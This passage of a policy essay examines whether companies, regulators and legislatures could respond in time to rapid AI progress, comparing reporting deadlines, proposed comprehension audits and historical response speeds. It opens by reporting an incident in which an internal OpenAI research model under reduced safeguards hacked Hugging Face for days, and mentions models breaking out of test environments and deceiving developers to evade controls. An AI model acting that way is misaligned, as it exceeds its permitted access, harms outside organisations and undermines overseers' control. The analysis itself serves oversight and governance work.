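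OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model, used only inside the company, that was working under reduced safeguards. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Paganini's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took more than a week to realise what its agent had done. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had known about it for some time. OpenAI shut down its training service on July 20, eleven days after the attack began.

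The response took weeks longer than eleven days if it is counted from the earliest warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

Problems are hard to notice in time partly because there is so much to read. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need about 49 hours to read them all. AI could help with this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems leave much fuller records of their work than people do, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Such monitoring helps people notice problems sooner only if somebody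 takes the alarms seriously.

### What companies have to report

Most of what governments know about AI development comes from the companies themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened its register of large AI developers and announced a team to enforce the law. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the AI Act.

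| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Regular reports | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Updated report on the most capable released models, normally every six months |

The Californian deadline comes from the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the European deadlines come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's 72-hour deadline, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the quarterly summaries. Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

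California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. If a company took 11 days to discover one and then used the whole period, the state would hear about it 26 days after it happened.

The state might also never hear about it. Under SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would have to fit that exception, and lawyers could easily argue for more than 15 days about whether it does. The European code suits such a case better because it gives companies five days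 to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage.

An intelligence explosion needn't begin with an incident, so regular reports matter more than incident reports. Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in them. Developers in California and New York must review the risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state's law defines the word. A whole company can also come to rely on a model that began as an experiment without anyone deciding to deploy it.

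An assessment can also go out of date quickly. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be very different. Whether the company has to tell anyone before its next quarterly summary depends largely on criteria it wrote itself.

Regulators also can't check much of what they receive. The two states get summaries instead of test results and can't independently verify them. European regulators get detailed reports when a company puts a model on the market, but for a model used only internally, they mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Even METR, which had access inside Anthropic, could publish little of its best evidence.

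SB 53 protects employees who handle catastrophic risks if they report concerns, and such reports may be the fastest way for bad news to get out. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

Chan and colleagues add that current rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measuring how much research spending goes to computing power rather than staff, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, among other things. Governments could collect several of these figures confidentially. A rise in spending on computing power relative to staff wouldn't prove that an intelligence explosion had started, but officials who saw the figure every month would have less to catch up on than if they learned of the rise from a leak.

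### Whether staff still understand the work

People inside the company can miss a danger too, if they no longer understand what they are approving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him and proposes a new kind of audit that would test the researchers' understanding instead of the AI's output.

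Independent auditors would work inside the company for months. They would choose an important piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting at short notice. It might last 90 minutes and would resemble an oral thesis defence.

Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. For every important part, at least one person would have to explain what it does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Nobody would have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. The auditors would grade what people understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit shouldn't help.

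If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depended on that work, even for internal use. A unit that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

The number of audits determines how soon a problem comes to light. If a share *f* of all research projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

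1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 17 audits every three months, the chance of finding at least one failure in that time is 99% if 25% of projects would fail an audit, but 58% if 5% would. At the 5% rate, reaching 99% takes 90 audits, or about 16 months. Auditors could improve these odds by first checking work that shows signs of hasty review. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one overworked team might account for most of them.

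If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, even 17 audits every three months could be slow. If one in four projects failed, the auditors would find their first failure after about three weeks on average. In that time, AI would advance as much as it now does in 30 weeks. But a company that really enforced the audits might never go that fast, because its research could not go beyond what its staff could explain. The audits would then mainly limit the speed of research, which is the best reason to expect companies to resist them. They are still a proposal, although Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside auditors the kind of access the audits would require.

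A team could also pass the audit while building something dangerous, because the audit would only establish that people knew what they were doing, not whether it was wise.

### How long decisions take

Laws usually take much longer than three weeks. California's SB 53 came into force just under a year after the legislature received it on January 7, 2025. Goodwin (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the whole effort took longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, then amended it after negotiations with the governor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act's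 rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025.

Those durations are for ordinary lawmaking and include the time legislators give companies to prepare. Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Britain's parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. It could do so partly because officials had already drafted much of the law for an influenza pandemic, after a 2016 exercise, Cygnus, exposed gaps in the country's plans.

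Regulators who already have the necessary powers can also act quickly. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Five weeks later, on June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which would stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes.

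An even faster response came during the crash itself. According to the market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an automatic mechanism paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The exchange had chosen this response when it installed the mechanism, so nobody had to decide to pause trading that afternoon.

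AI is a harder case than the market crash, where everyone could see that prices had collapsed and a mistaken five-minute pause in trading would have done little harm. A government might spend five weeks arguing about whether an apparent acceleration in AI progress was real. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that time pressure could lead to restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

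This month's response to new weaknesses in cryptography was quick too. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that unreleased AI models had found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, as The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies say the flaws don't affect those standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

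Officials could decide quickly in December because eight years of work had already produced a remedy. The American standards institute asked for proposals in 2016, because of the separate threat from quantum computers, and published the first finished standards in 2024. Replacing the old methods still takes time, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

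Tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, give some idea of how decisions about AI might go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game whose players act for governments and AI companies. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the game world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

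These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and the organisers decide what happens and when. Players also settle in an afternoon what real governments might negotiate for years. So the games are better evidence about where decisions stall than about how long they take. Chan and colleagues want governments to run war games about an intelligence explosion. A useful version would send real officials an ambiguous warning on an ordinary working day and measure how long they took to respond.

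### Whether defenders can keep up

The quickest response is often to stop something, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Protecting everyone else from a dangerous capability takes longer, and how long depends on how much of the work AI can do.

Even in digital fields, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, somebody has to check and install the fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that had only been reported to the people who maintain the software.

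That percentage probably makes the defence look somewhat worse than it is, because some reports may have been recent when it was calculated, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, the backlog suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. If an AI writes a fix in an hour and a volunteer needs a week to check it, an AI ten times as fast saves only 54 minutes. Letting AI do the checking would save far more time, but then the maintainers would have to trust it.

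Vaccines show how much longer a physical defence can take. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. The American regulator authorised it on December 18, about 11 months later, when most people in the world had not yet had a first dose. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week.

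Preparation can shorten the physical steps as well. Governments can build vaccine factories, stockpile masks and improve ventilation before they know which virus is coming. The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of AI that can forecast attacks, which would help defenders if it came before AI that made biological weapons much easier to build. They also suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

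### Which responses would still fit

Applying the timing condition to these durations requires an assumption about the window. Suppose that, after the first clear warning, AI can make as much progress as it now makes in a year before human decisions stop mattering. The window is then 365 days at today's pace, about 183 days at twice that pace and about 37 days at ten times that pace.

For government responses, assume that the company discovers the danger after 11 days and reports it 15 days later, as California allows. Carrying out a decision takes another week, which is a guess. The totals are:

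| Response, and who makes it | Days | Today's pace (365) | Twice (183) | Ten times (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own system, as OpenAI did | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A government carries out a plan with an agreed trigger | 33 | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| A parliament passes a law it has already drafted, in six days | 39 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A regulator writes a new rule, as in 2010 | 68 | Yes | Yes | No |
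| Companies replace their own cryptography | up to 207 | Yes | Only if they finish early | No |
| A drug company gets a new vaccine authorised, as in 2020 | 342 | Barely | No | No |
| A state passes a new law, at the speed of SB 53 | 385 | No | No | No |

The cryptography figure covers the time from the companies' announcement to the end of June 2027. The vaccine figure starts from the publication of the genome. The state law figure already includes the time before the law takes effect, so there is no extra week to add.

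If the pace of AI progress doubled once more, most of these responses would still meet the deadline. The ordinary law misses it by 20 days even at today's pace. At ten times that pace, which AI progress would reach after about a year and a half in Chan and colleagues' illustration, only the company and a government with a plan ready would respond in time.

Reporting deadlines matter at that speed. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the government would hear 12 days sooner and the drafted law would arrive on day 27, in time even at ten times today's pace. The regulator's new rule would still be too late, arriving on day 56, because it takes five weeks to write however early the report arrives.

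The results depend heavily on how much progress the window contains, which nobody knows. At ten times today's pace, three years' worth of progress would take about 110 days, giving the regulator plenty of time. Three months' worth would take about nine days, and even the company would respond too late. Missing early signs could also make a response too late. With a window of 37 days, a company that overlooked four weeks of signs and then took 11 days to respond would act on day 39, two days after the window closed.

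A company that stops its system also gives everyone else more time to respond. At ten times today's pace, AI would make 110 days' worth of progress in the 11 days before the company acted. If the company then went back to today's pace, the remaining 255 days' worth would take 255 days. The regulator could write its rule, parliament could pass the drafted law and the companies could replace their cryptography before the window closed on day 266.

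A short pause helps much less. If the company stopped for two weeks and then resumed at ten times today's pace, the window would close on about day 51 instead of day 37. The drafted law would arrive in time, but the regulator's rule wouldn't. Both calculations also assume that no rival is at the same stage. If a rival were, and continued at full speed, its window would still close on day 37, however long the first company waited.
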